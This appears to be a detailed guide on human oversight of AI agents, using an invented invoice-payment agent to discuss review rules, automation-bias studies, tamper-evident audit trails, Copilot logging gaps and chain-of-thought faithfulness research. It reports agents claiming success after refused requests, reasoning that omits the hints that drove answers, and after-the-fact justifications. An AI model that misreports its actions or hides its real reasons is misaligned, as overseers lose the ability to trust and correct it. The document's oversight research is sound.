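Reviewing all 1,200 invoices for two minutes each would take 40 hours a day, the work of five full-time employees. The company has to choose, and a simple rule is to review a payment if:

chance of error × chance the reviewer catches it × loss the company couldn't recover > cost of the review

The loss from a wrong payment depends on its size and how easily the manufacturer can reverse it. If the manufacturer overpays a regular supplier, it can deduct the excess from the next invoice, but it may not be able to recover money sent to a stranger. Errors are more likely in new or uncertain cases. In the next table, the error rates are invented and each review costs $1.50 in wages. The last two columns show the smallest unrecoverable loss that would justify a review.

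| Payment | Chance of error | If the reviewer catches half of errors | If the reviewer catches one in seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known supplier, nothing new | 0.1% | $3,000 | $10,500 |
| First invoice after a price change | 1% | $300 | $1,050 |
| First payment to a new bank account | 5% | $60 | $210 |

A company that reviewed only payments above $5,000 would miss both the $900 invoices in the pricing example and a $4,000 payment to an unfamiliar account.

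For a shared-cause error, the loss should include later payments the same fault would affect. The first invoice after the price-list update was only $400 too high, but an employee who caught it could have saved the company $244,800. Having someone approve the update itself may be better still. If the company changes ten supplier records or prices a day, checking those changes takes far less time than checking the payments that depend on them.

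Reviewing payments alone can also miss the agent's other actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which studies software developers, separates the code an agent produces from the actions it takes along the way, because the effects of those actions may never appear in the code. Similarly, a reviewer who saw only a correct payment to Brandt Fittings Ltd wouldn't know that the agent had also overwritten the GmbH's bank details.

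Uncertainty is the hardest of these factors to measure, since the agent gets no warning of a silent error. Conflicting sources or a failed check are better signs of uncertainty than the agent's stated confidence. Some teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues had a second model score each answer, then sent experts the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample helps find mistakes that the scoring model misses.

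### How well people catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

Wrong AI suggestions can strongly affect experts' judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed they were seeing suggestions from a new AI product, but the researchers had supplied them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 (30%) were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced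 radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The 30% error rate was probably much higher than a company would accept.

Frequent approval requests can also make human review less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which can ask users to approve individual commands. During each session, researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

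Anthropic used these results to support a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an accounts clerk would. The classifier's success also may not carry over to bad data, because it looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and a payment to the wrong account looks like any other payment.

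*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested silent errors, which are closer to that problem. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are would be a poor way to find mistakes.

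Skill in the task seemed to help, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but the groups were small, with seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Part of that gap may be the time it took to repair the code, but it still suggests that a two-minute review is too short for a subtle error.

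A warning about one error may not keep people alert for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These are too few cases to estimate how quickly attention fades, but they are a reason for further testing.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed an interface for reviewing an agent's work that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The sample is too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

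An unclear approval request can let a harmful action through. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the command's effect clear. An invoice reviewer would also struggle to judge a payment from a screen that showed only an amount and an account number. The screen should also show the previous account, the agreed price and any check that failed.

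Expert review can work in some settings. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used a language model to assess patients. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses, though this figure may leave out errors they didn't notice. They usually identified the false statements, and assessments made with the model contained fewer errors overall. They could check the model's statements against the patient's test results, but a clerk who sees only an agent's summary has nothing to check it against.

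*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing. A company can test its reviewers by planting errors among the payments awaiting approval, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). If a reviewer sees one planted error each working day and catches 10 of 20 in a month, the true catch rate is probably between 30% and 70%. The company can use that rate in its rule for choosing payments for review, and give the reviewer a break or different work if the rate falls. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge employees' performance.

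### How much review agents get in practice

The largest measurements come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own customers. Researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface and had Claude judge each one from its context. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

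Anthropic treats the 73% figure as an upper bound on human involvement. A person could count as involved without approving the action, for example by writing the original request, and Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. On the other hand, the researchers couldn't see reviews that happened later in a customer's own systems.

The sample also covers only one provider. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, while finance and other business uses each made up a few per cent at most. Agents that make more calls also count for more in the sample. An invoice agent might make a payment in every tenth call, so its share of irreversible actions could be much higher.

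New Claude Code users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. The most experienced users may also have harder tasks or have trusted the agent more from the start.

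More recent figures show how many actions a user would have to watch. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Anthropic reports that by the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval requests. Users approved 97% of the requests they received, although most of those were probably safe.

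*Measuring Agents in Production* covers a wider range of businesses but far fewer agents. Between July and October 2025, Pan and colleagues received 306 survey responses from people who build agents, 86 of them about systems in production or a pilot. Of the 60 who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to evaluate the agent's output. That figure includes evaluation during development, so it doesn't measure how many actions people approve in daily use.

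Even a random sample of 31 answers would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The researchers recruited volunteers through AI events, an online course and professional networks rather than sampling at random, and the volunteers could skip any question. Teams whose agents had failed, or whose employers forbade them to talk, were probably less likely to take part. Pan and colleagues say their results aren't estimates of how common each practice is. Neither they nor Anthropic measured how often a person checks a payment before an agent makes it.

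### Whether human approval is still workable

Some writers think agents now work too fast for people to approve their actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approving each action an agent takes on a long task "impossible by construction". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more work than people can review and reviewers start approving it by reflex. This can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it.

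In destinationCRM's *The New AI Risk for Marketers*, Stu Sjouwerman, who runs an AI company, claims without citing evidence that security executives increasingly agree traditional human approval isn't viable. He wants people to set thresholds and handle exceptions instead.

Anthropic also argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, it found serious harm the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose the mode themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

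Mitchell and colleagues agree that current approval systems work badly, and argue that supervising agents gradually weakens the skills that supervision needs. But they want companies to improve human oversight rather than give it up, because no test before release can cover everything a flexible agent might do. They suggest grouping related actions into one review, having software check whatever needs no judgement, rotating staff between tasks, and having reviewers regularly do the work without AI. Their paper draws on earlier research and doesn't test these measures together.

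Yan's experiment gives some support to approving individual actions. 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another had a model review them, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending or deleting. The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions. Per-action approval blocked 20 percentage points more than that, and automated review about 15 points more.

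The standing rules did badly mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions when the agent asked. So fewer requests didn't make these participants more careful. But a day with 18 actions can't show how people would cope with 1,200, and in Anthropic's test the catch rate fell as requests accumulated.

People also seem to pay more attention to some decisions than to others. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of its requests to perform single actions. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found a mistake, but the 39% rate suggests that they don't approve plans by reflex.

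Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different things by "action". If the manufacturer's agent makes ten tool calls per invoice, it makes 12,000 a day, and nobody could usefully approve them all. But it makes only 1,200 payments, and the company might select 60 for a person to check. At ten minutes each, that takes ten hours a day, or a little more than one full-time job. The agent's speed matters less than the number of reviews, because an invoice due on Friday can wait until Thursday afternoon for approval. An agent that answers customers in a live conversation doesn't have that time, so it needs tighter limits on what it can do alone.

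## Recording what the agent read, decided and did

Some wrong payments will get past every check, limit and reviewer. When a supplier complains about one, the company has to work out what the agent read weeks or months earlier, and by then someone may have changed those records. An audit trail can preserve that information if it records the right details and nobody can edit it undetected.

### What an ordinary payment log leaves out

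In the second run of the Brandt example, an invoice from Brandt Fittings GmbH showed bank account A, but the agent paid account B because the supplier table wrongly listed that account. The manufacturer's payment software might log this as "12 March, 10:42, $4,800 to account B, invoice 7731, user M. Keller, accepted".

Every detail in that line is correct, but it doesn't show that an agent made the payment, because the agent used Keller's login. It also doesn't show where account B came from. After the GmbH complains, an employee corrects the table to account A. An investigator who then compares the log with the table will see a payment under Keller's name to an account the table doesn't list. That looks like fraud by Keller, but the agent copied the account number that was in the table that morning.

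In conventional software, the person who logs in usually also chooses the action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that with agents, a person may make the request while a model chooses the action, separate software holds the login and another service carries out the request. They argue that a company needs to establish whose authority the agent used, for what task and through which chain of delegation.

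Many developers already use tracing tools that save an agent's prompts and tool calls. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) notes that these tools help people fix faults but rely on the operator being honest, since the operator can edit the logs. The logs are therefore weak evidence in a dispute between the operator and someone else.

The missing facts often exist but are scattered across too many places. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version and instructions were in use that day and who had approved them. In many companies, that means searching software release logs, configuration files and email threads.

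### A sufficient entry for one payment

The table shows an entry that would explain the payment to account B. It combines the fields in *Agent Flight Recorder* with those in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, and all the values are invented.

| Field | Entry for the payment in run 2 |
|---|---|
| Task and requester | "Pay the approved invoices due this week"; M. Keller started the run at 10:30 |
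| Agent identity and authority | Invoice agent, using its own account; may pay listed suppliers up to $5,000 per invoice |
| Model and prompt version | Exact version of the model; payment instructions, version 14 |
| Data as read, with time and source | Supplier row 2208, version 6, read at 10:41: account B. The agent wrote version 6 in run 1, using an invoice from Brandt Fittings Ltd. Invoice 7731, received by email on 11 March: account A. Saved note from run 1: "Brandt has changed banks" |
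| Tool call and return | Request: pay $4,800 to account B. Return: bank accepted the instruction |
| Rule or approval | Account matches supplier row: passed. Amount within limit: passed. No person reviewed the payment |
| Effect | $4,800 left the company's account; invoice 7731 changed from "open" to "paid" |
| Links to earlier entries | The previous entry in this run; the entry in run 1 that changed row 2208 |

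The fourth field shows that the invoice and the table disagreed, and that the table's value came from a different company's invoice. The entry has to include the value itself or a permanent version number, because a link to row 2208 would show only what the row contains today. The last field leads back to run 1, where the mistake began.

The sixth field shows why the controls failed. The check comparing the account with the supplier row passed because the row itself was wrong. A log that listed only failed checks would not show whether this check had passed or had never run.

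Bindschaedler and colleagues distinguish the action the model proposed from the one the software carried out. The two can differ, for example if the payment software rounds an amount or blocks a request. Blocked requests need log entries too, since an agent that tries the same forbidden payment 50 times is probably acting on bad data.

The record of an action's effect should come from the system the agent acted on, because agents sometimes report success after a request was refused. For a payment, that means adding a second entry to the record when the money appears on the bank statement.

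Some entries should cover decisions people make about the agent. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording approvals, temporary exemptions from a rule and formal statements (for example, that testing is complete) in the same trail as the technical events. Each entry would include the person responsible, the reason and the conditions. The payment entry can then identify the agent's instructions simply as "version 14", because another entry shows who approved that version and for which suppliers.

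Separate fields also make a trail easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted an incident in an artificial log and searched for the one relevant safety check. A text search of ordinary logs returned 79 results, including that check, while a search of the dedicated field returned only that check. The researchers designed both the incident and the searches, so the benefit might be smaller in real investigations.

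### How a hash chain reveals changes

A detailed entry is of little use if someone can rewrite it after the supplier complains. The usual protection relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short code called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64 characters whether the input is one word or a whole contract. Changing a single digit of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

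In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads account B in the supplier row | (start) | 4f2a |
| 2 | Agent pays $4,800 to account B | 4f2a | 91c7 |
| 3 | Agent marks invoice 7731 as paid | 91c7 | d03e |

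Suppose the administrator of the supplier table wants to hide the fault and blame the agent, so he changes "account B" in entry 1 to "account A". The hash of entry 1 becomes, say, b86d, but entry 2 still contains the old hash, 4f2a. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will see the mismatch.

The administrator could write b86d into entry 2, but that changes the hash of entry 2, so entry 3 no longer matches. If he corrects entry 3 as well, the chain is consistent again, but its last hash is no longer d03e. An outside auditor who had saved d03e would detect the forgery, but nobody could detect it without a saved copy.

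Even a careless forger can alter or delete the last entry undetected, because no later entry contains its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues altered or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and checking the chain revealed the change at every position except the last entry. They evidently didn't rewrite the rest of the chain after each change, since doing so would have hidden all the changes.

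Someone can also cut entries off the end of the chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that recalculating the chain confirms that nobody has truncated it, but this is true only if the checker knows what the last entry should be, because entries 1 and 2 alone form a valid chain.

Anyone with a trusted copy of the last hash can use the chain to prove that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the entries up to that point, but not that the log is complete. If the agent makes a payment through software that isn't connected to the recorder, the payment is never logged and the chain still passes the check. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their design.

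A chain also does not prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. An attacker who controls the agent's computer can add false entries, and the chain will protect them just as it protects true ones. An entry can also accurately record a wrong value. Entry 1 correctly records that the agent read account B, but B was the wrong account.

A company can check whether the trail is complete by comparing it with records that the agent's software doesn't produce. If the bank statement lists 1,200 payments and the trail contains 1,197, three entries are missing. Data that the agent only reads is harder to check because reading a file doesn't show up on a bank statement, so the company would need the database or file store to keep its own log of each access.

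### What each kind of protection costs

Append-only storage lets software add entries but not change or delete them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a database with write-once retention settings, or simple files strengthened with outside timestamps. With append-only storage alone, the company must still trust whoever administers it.

Anchoring means sending the latest hash to a person or service outside the company's control. This could be an auditor, a timestamping authority (a service that signs a hash together with the date) or a transparency log (an append-only public list). The Agent Flight Recorder uses a public blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain. None of these options requires the company to share the entries.

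To save money, the Flight Recorder anchors entries in batches, typically of 100. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, forming a Merkle tree. To prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 100, the company has to reveal only that entry and seven hashes.

| Protection | What it adds | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only storage | Blocks edits and deletions | An administrator who changes the settings or replaces the store | Storage fees, which neither paper measures |
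| Hash chain | Reveals edits, deletions and reordering before the last entry | A forger who rewrites everything after the change | Less than 0.05 milliseconds per entry |
| Anchoring on a blockchain | Reveals a rewritten chain, or two conflicting versions of it | Changes to entries made since the last anchor | $2.30 or $6,885 per 100,000 entries, depending on the blockchain |

The conflicting versions in the last row arise when a company shows one log to its auditor and another to a supplier. Each log's chain is internally consistent, so neither reader would notice a problem by checking only their own version. In the researchers' tests, anchoring was the only layer that exposed the conflict.

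Both prices assume batches of 100. The higher one is for Ethereum's main network and the lower one is for a network built on top of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured on a test network how much computation each anchor needs, but they assumed the fees, so real costs will move with the market. At their prices, anchoring the manufacturer's 12,000 tool calls a day would cost about $100 a year on the cheaper network and about $300,000 on the main one.

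Computing time is a minor concern. Plain logging took 20 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 272 bytes per entry, and the paper's full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Most of the extra bytes came from recording more fields. The paper's summary describes the increase as about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but its detailed results show that these are totals that include plain logging. The workloads were mainly artificial, but in a replay of five real runs by a programming agent, the increase was also small, at about 14 microseconds.

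The researchers say that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits. If two companies have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They think a blockchain can be justified when the parties in a dispute have never agreed on anyone to trust, although they didn't test the alternatives against each other. The manufacturer could probably just send its external auditor one hash a day, so that at most a day's entries could be rewritten without detection.

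### Two gaps in Microsoft's logs

Missing entries are a problem even at large software companies. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that reads a company's files to answer employees' questions, and Microsoft's audit log is supposed to list the files it used. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was testing a product that relied on the log when he found by accident that it omitted some of these files. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a user could keep a file out of the log by asking Copilot to summarise it without linking to it.

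Accounts differ on how much was missing. Korman calls the log empty, while Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an entry that lacked the file's name. Such an entry could have shown an investigator that Copilot answered a question, but not which document it used. When Office 365 IT Pros made a similar request to Copilot after Microsoft's fix, the entry listed the files.

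According to Korman's article, Microsoft rated the fault "important", scheduled the full fix for 17 August and told him three days earlier that it had no plans to inform customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, the technology chief of another security company, had already disclosed the fault. heise online's *AI assistant* dates that disclosure to a conference talk in August 2024, so the fault may have gone unfixed for a year or more.

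Nobody has published a count of the missing entries. Korman claimed that any organisation using Copilot probably had an inaccurate log, but he inferred this from how easily he triggered the fault. The reported fault was an omission, so heise online's headline that Copilot "falsified" access logs goes too far. A hash chain would not have helped, because it would have preserved the incomplete entries unchanged.

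A second gap concerned changes to agents themselves. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), by Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reports that four kinds of change in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, produced no log entry in August 2025: removing an agent's login requirement, turning off the recording of its conversations, sharing it with other employees and publishing a new version. Someone with permission to edit an agent could make any of these changes.

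An insider could combine these changes to hide a theft of data. They could open the agent to anonymous users, switch off its conversation log, publish the new version and then question it from outside the company. The security team would have no record of the changes or the conversations. Datadog describes this as a possible attack and doesn't report any actual cases.

Microsoft had fixed all four by October, but in November Datadog found that two of them, the login and conversation-log changes, were again missing from the log. The log later sometimes recorded one of the two. In March 2026, Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

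A company can look for such gaps as Datadog did. An employee performs a list of known actions, waits a day for delayed entries and checks that each action appears in the log. For the invoice agent, the list should include reading a supplier row, making a dummy payment, changing the agent's instructions and switching off its logging. The company should repeat the test regularly, since Datadog's October test would have given false reassurance by November.

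### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act will require AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists specific contents only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the times of each use and the people who verified the results.

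Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or put their name on it, to keep its logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws can set a different period.

None of these duties applied in October 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

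An agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit probably falls within the high-risk categories, but one that only pays suppliers probably doesn't. Company and tax law may require records of payments whether or not the agent is in one of those categories.

Six months is also short compared with how long some errors last. Michigan's unemployment agency let its software decide fraud cases for about two years, and Robodebt ran for more than four. An organisation that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence of its first wrong decisions long before anyone investigated them. The longest time a company thinks an error could plausibly go undetected is a better guide to how long to keep logs than the legal minimum.

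Lawyers and engineers have not settled how detailed a log must be. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* links the purposes in Article 12 to familiar engineering practices, such as logging each use of a model and keeping versions of its data. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) interprets the article as requiring more than logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or blockchains, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge.

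Outside the EU's rules, many of the standards companies can follow are voluntary. Ojewale and colleagues cite one voluntary framework, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which recommends that organisations keep records to support oversight and investigation.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent international statement, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents includes auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing risk. The companion report also warns that no single party can make agents reliable, because developers, users and cloud providers each control part of the system. The Singapore Consensus describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document",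 so it creates no legal duties.

### Privacy, secrecy and storage

A complete audit trail for an invoice agent would contain suppliers' bank details, negotiated prices and employees' names in one place. An attacker might learn more from it than from the supplier table. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* gives this risk as one reason Microsoft's general audit log contains details such as who used Copilot and when, but not the text of questions and answers. That text is available through separate compliance records, according to Office 365 IT Pros.

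Ojewale and colleagues propose a similar split. The main trail would hold hashes and summaries with the sensitive parts removed, plus a pointer to the full text in a store that fewer people can open. To share evidence with another company, the owner could publish a signed reference and a few harmless details, such as a model's version, without revealing the record.

Hashes don't always hide the original values. Any one bank has few enough possible account numbers that a computer could hash them all and compare the results with the trail. Adding a long random number to each value before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company keeps the random number secret.

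Erasure is a harder problem, because a person may have a legal right to have their data deleted, but deleting an entry breaks the chain. The Flight Recorder encrypts the full content, stores it outside the chain and destroys the key when the content must be erased. The chain still contains the hash, so it remains intact even though nobody can read the content.

The same keys let a company show an auditor three entries out of a thousand. Each entry has its own key, which the software calculates from a key for the whole batch. Anyone who obtains the batch key, such as through a court order, can therefore read every entry in the batch. Destroying one entry's key doesn't erase the entry while the batch key exists, because the company can calculate the entry's key again. To erase one supplier's details, the company would have to replace the batch key and re-encrypt whatever it wanted to keep.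 Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies European data protection law. They say compliance depends on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining details still point to a person.

Detailed records can also create legal work. Office 365 IT Pros reports a law firm's warning that the other side in a lawsuit could demand a file if the log shows Copilot opened it while answering a question, even if Copilot used it only briefly. This gives companies a reason to record less, but the same entry might clear an employee like Keller.

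Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of the record because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and some model providers may forbid customers to log it. But in the tests with planted errors, the reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. If its contract permits, a company could keep this reasoning in the restricted store for a shorter period than the rest of the entry.

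Storage costs depend mostly on how much text the company keeps. At 512 bytes per entry, the manufacturer's 12,000 tool calls a day would take up about 2.2 gigabytes a year. If the manufacturer also saved all the text the model received at each step, at an assumed 50 kilobytes per call, the total would be about 220 gigabytes a year. That still fits on an ordinary disk, but storage would be a real expense for a company with a thousand times as many calls. Much of the text repeats from one step to the next, so the software can store each passage once and refer to it by its hash.

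Companies often save space by deleting full text after a set period and keeping the hashes. They can use a hash to confirm that a copy from elsewhere is genuine, such as an invoice the supplier still has, but they can't restore the text if no copy survives. Deleting by age alone is risky for the invoice agent, because the entry that explains a wrong payment may be much older than the payment. The manufacturer should keep the entry for run 1 as long as any payment depends on the bank account the agent wrote into the table in that run.

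## Explaining an agent's action and finding where the error began

In the earlier valve example, a supplier billed the manufacturer $14.20 per valve instead of the agreed $12.40. Suppose the supplier's record also wrongly lists $14.20, so the agent pays for all 500 valves and the company loses $900. The audit trail contains everything the agent read in that run: the invoice, the record, an email about prices and the company's payment rules. It doesn't show which of them made the agent pay.

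The easiest way to find out why the agent made the payment is to ask it, but its answer is weak evidence. The question starts a new call to the model, which reads the trace and writes a plausible reply. The model has no memory of the computation that led to the payment, so it is in much the same position as an outsider reading the same trace. The reply might cite a price rise only because the email mentions one. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026), drawing on earlier research, warns that agents' stated reasons for using a tool may be justifications made up afterwards. Asking can still save time by giving an employee somewhere to look first.

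The reasoning text the model wrote during the run is better evidence. The model wrote it before the payment, so it could have influenced the payment, and it may contain doubts that the final answer leaves out. But it can omit the real cause or include reasons that made no difference. To test a cause, the company has to replay the run with one input changed and see whether the agent still overpays.

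| Source of explanation | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer when asked afterwards | A possible cause to check | The model may build a likely reason from the trace |
| Reasoning text from the run | What the model wrote before it acted | It may omit the real cause |
| Replay with one input changed | Whether that input changes how often the error occurs | There may be too few runs, or the replay may differ from the original in other ways |

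### Whether reasoning text names the real cause

Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's explanation is faithful. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without help. The researchers then add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, so a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

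Anthropic used this method in its 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily an accurate one.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A second scoring method put the overall rate at 82.6% for the same cases. These percentages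 depend heavily on the test, so a company can't use them as error rates for its own agent.

Models also acknowledged some types of hint more often than others. They acknowledged a supposedly leaked answer key in 79.4% of cases, but acknowledged a false claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation in only 35.5%. The false claim resembles the note in the Brandt example, which the invoice agent had saved in an earlier run. If agents behave like the models in this test, their reasoning may often omit such a note even when it caused the payment.

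A company that keeps only final answers would lose much of this information. In a cruder keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the method itself, arguing from tests on three fairly small models that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider a new fact, and the reasoning might accurately describe how that fact led to the answer. This is a fair objection to calling the reasoning false, but it helps less when someone is looking for a faulty record, because reasoning that never mentions the record won't lead them to it.

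Researchers can also change the reasoning text and observe what the agent does next. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used pairs of task histories, one with a file locked and the other with it unlocked. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 37 pairs and the locked one in 4. Given the reasoning written for the opposite case, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs and the unlocked one in 4. The text clearly affected this model's actions, but the effect was much weaker in Qwen3.5-9B, where the counts changed from 12 unlocked and 7 locked to 7 unlocked and 12 locked.

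Sometimes an agent's reasoning makes almost no difference to its answer. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes an agent that had to start from the premise that people don't cause climate change, yet reached nearly the same final answer as before. The two results may differ because the model had learned about climate change in training, but could learn which file was locked only from the text of the run. A supplier's price is more like the locked file, since the model probably didn't learn it in training. Reasoning text may therefore have more influence on invoice work, but neither experiment tested that.

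*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that the main gap is between an agent's reasoning and its decision. Agents carry out the decisions they state, but they can fail to draw correct conclusions from their own reasoning. An invoice agent might correctly write that the contract price is $12.40 and still decide to pay $14.20. Newer models may not make investigations easier, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

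### Replaying the valve payment

To test whether the supplier record caused the overpayment, the manufacturer restores the run to the point just before the agent read the record. It then reruns the agent from there 20 times with the wrong price and 20 times with the corrected one, using a dummy payment tool. The table shows two invented results.

| Overpayments with the wrong record | Overpayments with the corrected record | What the result suggests |
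|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | The record caused most of the overpayments |
| 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 | There is no sign that the record mattered |

If the record made no difference, a gap as large as 19 against 1 would occur by chance less than once in 100 million such tests. A gap of 12 against 11 is well within normal variation, but it doesn't rule out the record as a cause. With so few runs, the wrong price could still raise the overpayment rate by as much as 35 percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference between 60% and 40% would take about 100 runs of each version.

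The second result shows that the agent overpays about half the time even with the right price, so the company should next change something else, such as the email or the payment rules.

Running each version once wouldn't be enough. If the true rates were 60% and 55%, as in the second row, the agent would overpay with the wrong record and pay correctly with the right one in 27% of such pairs (0.6 × 0.45). The company would then blame the record because of a chance result.

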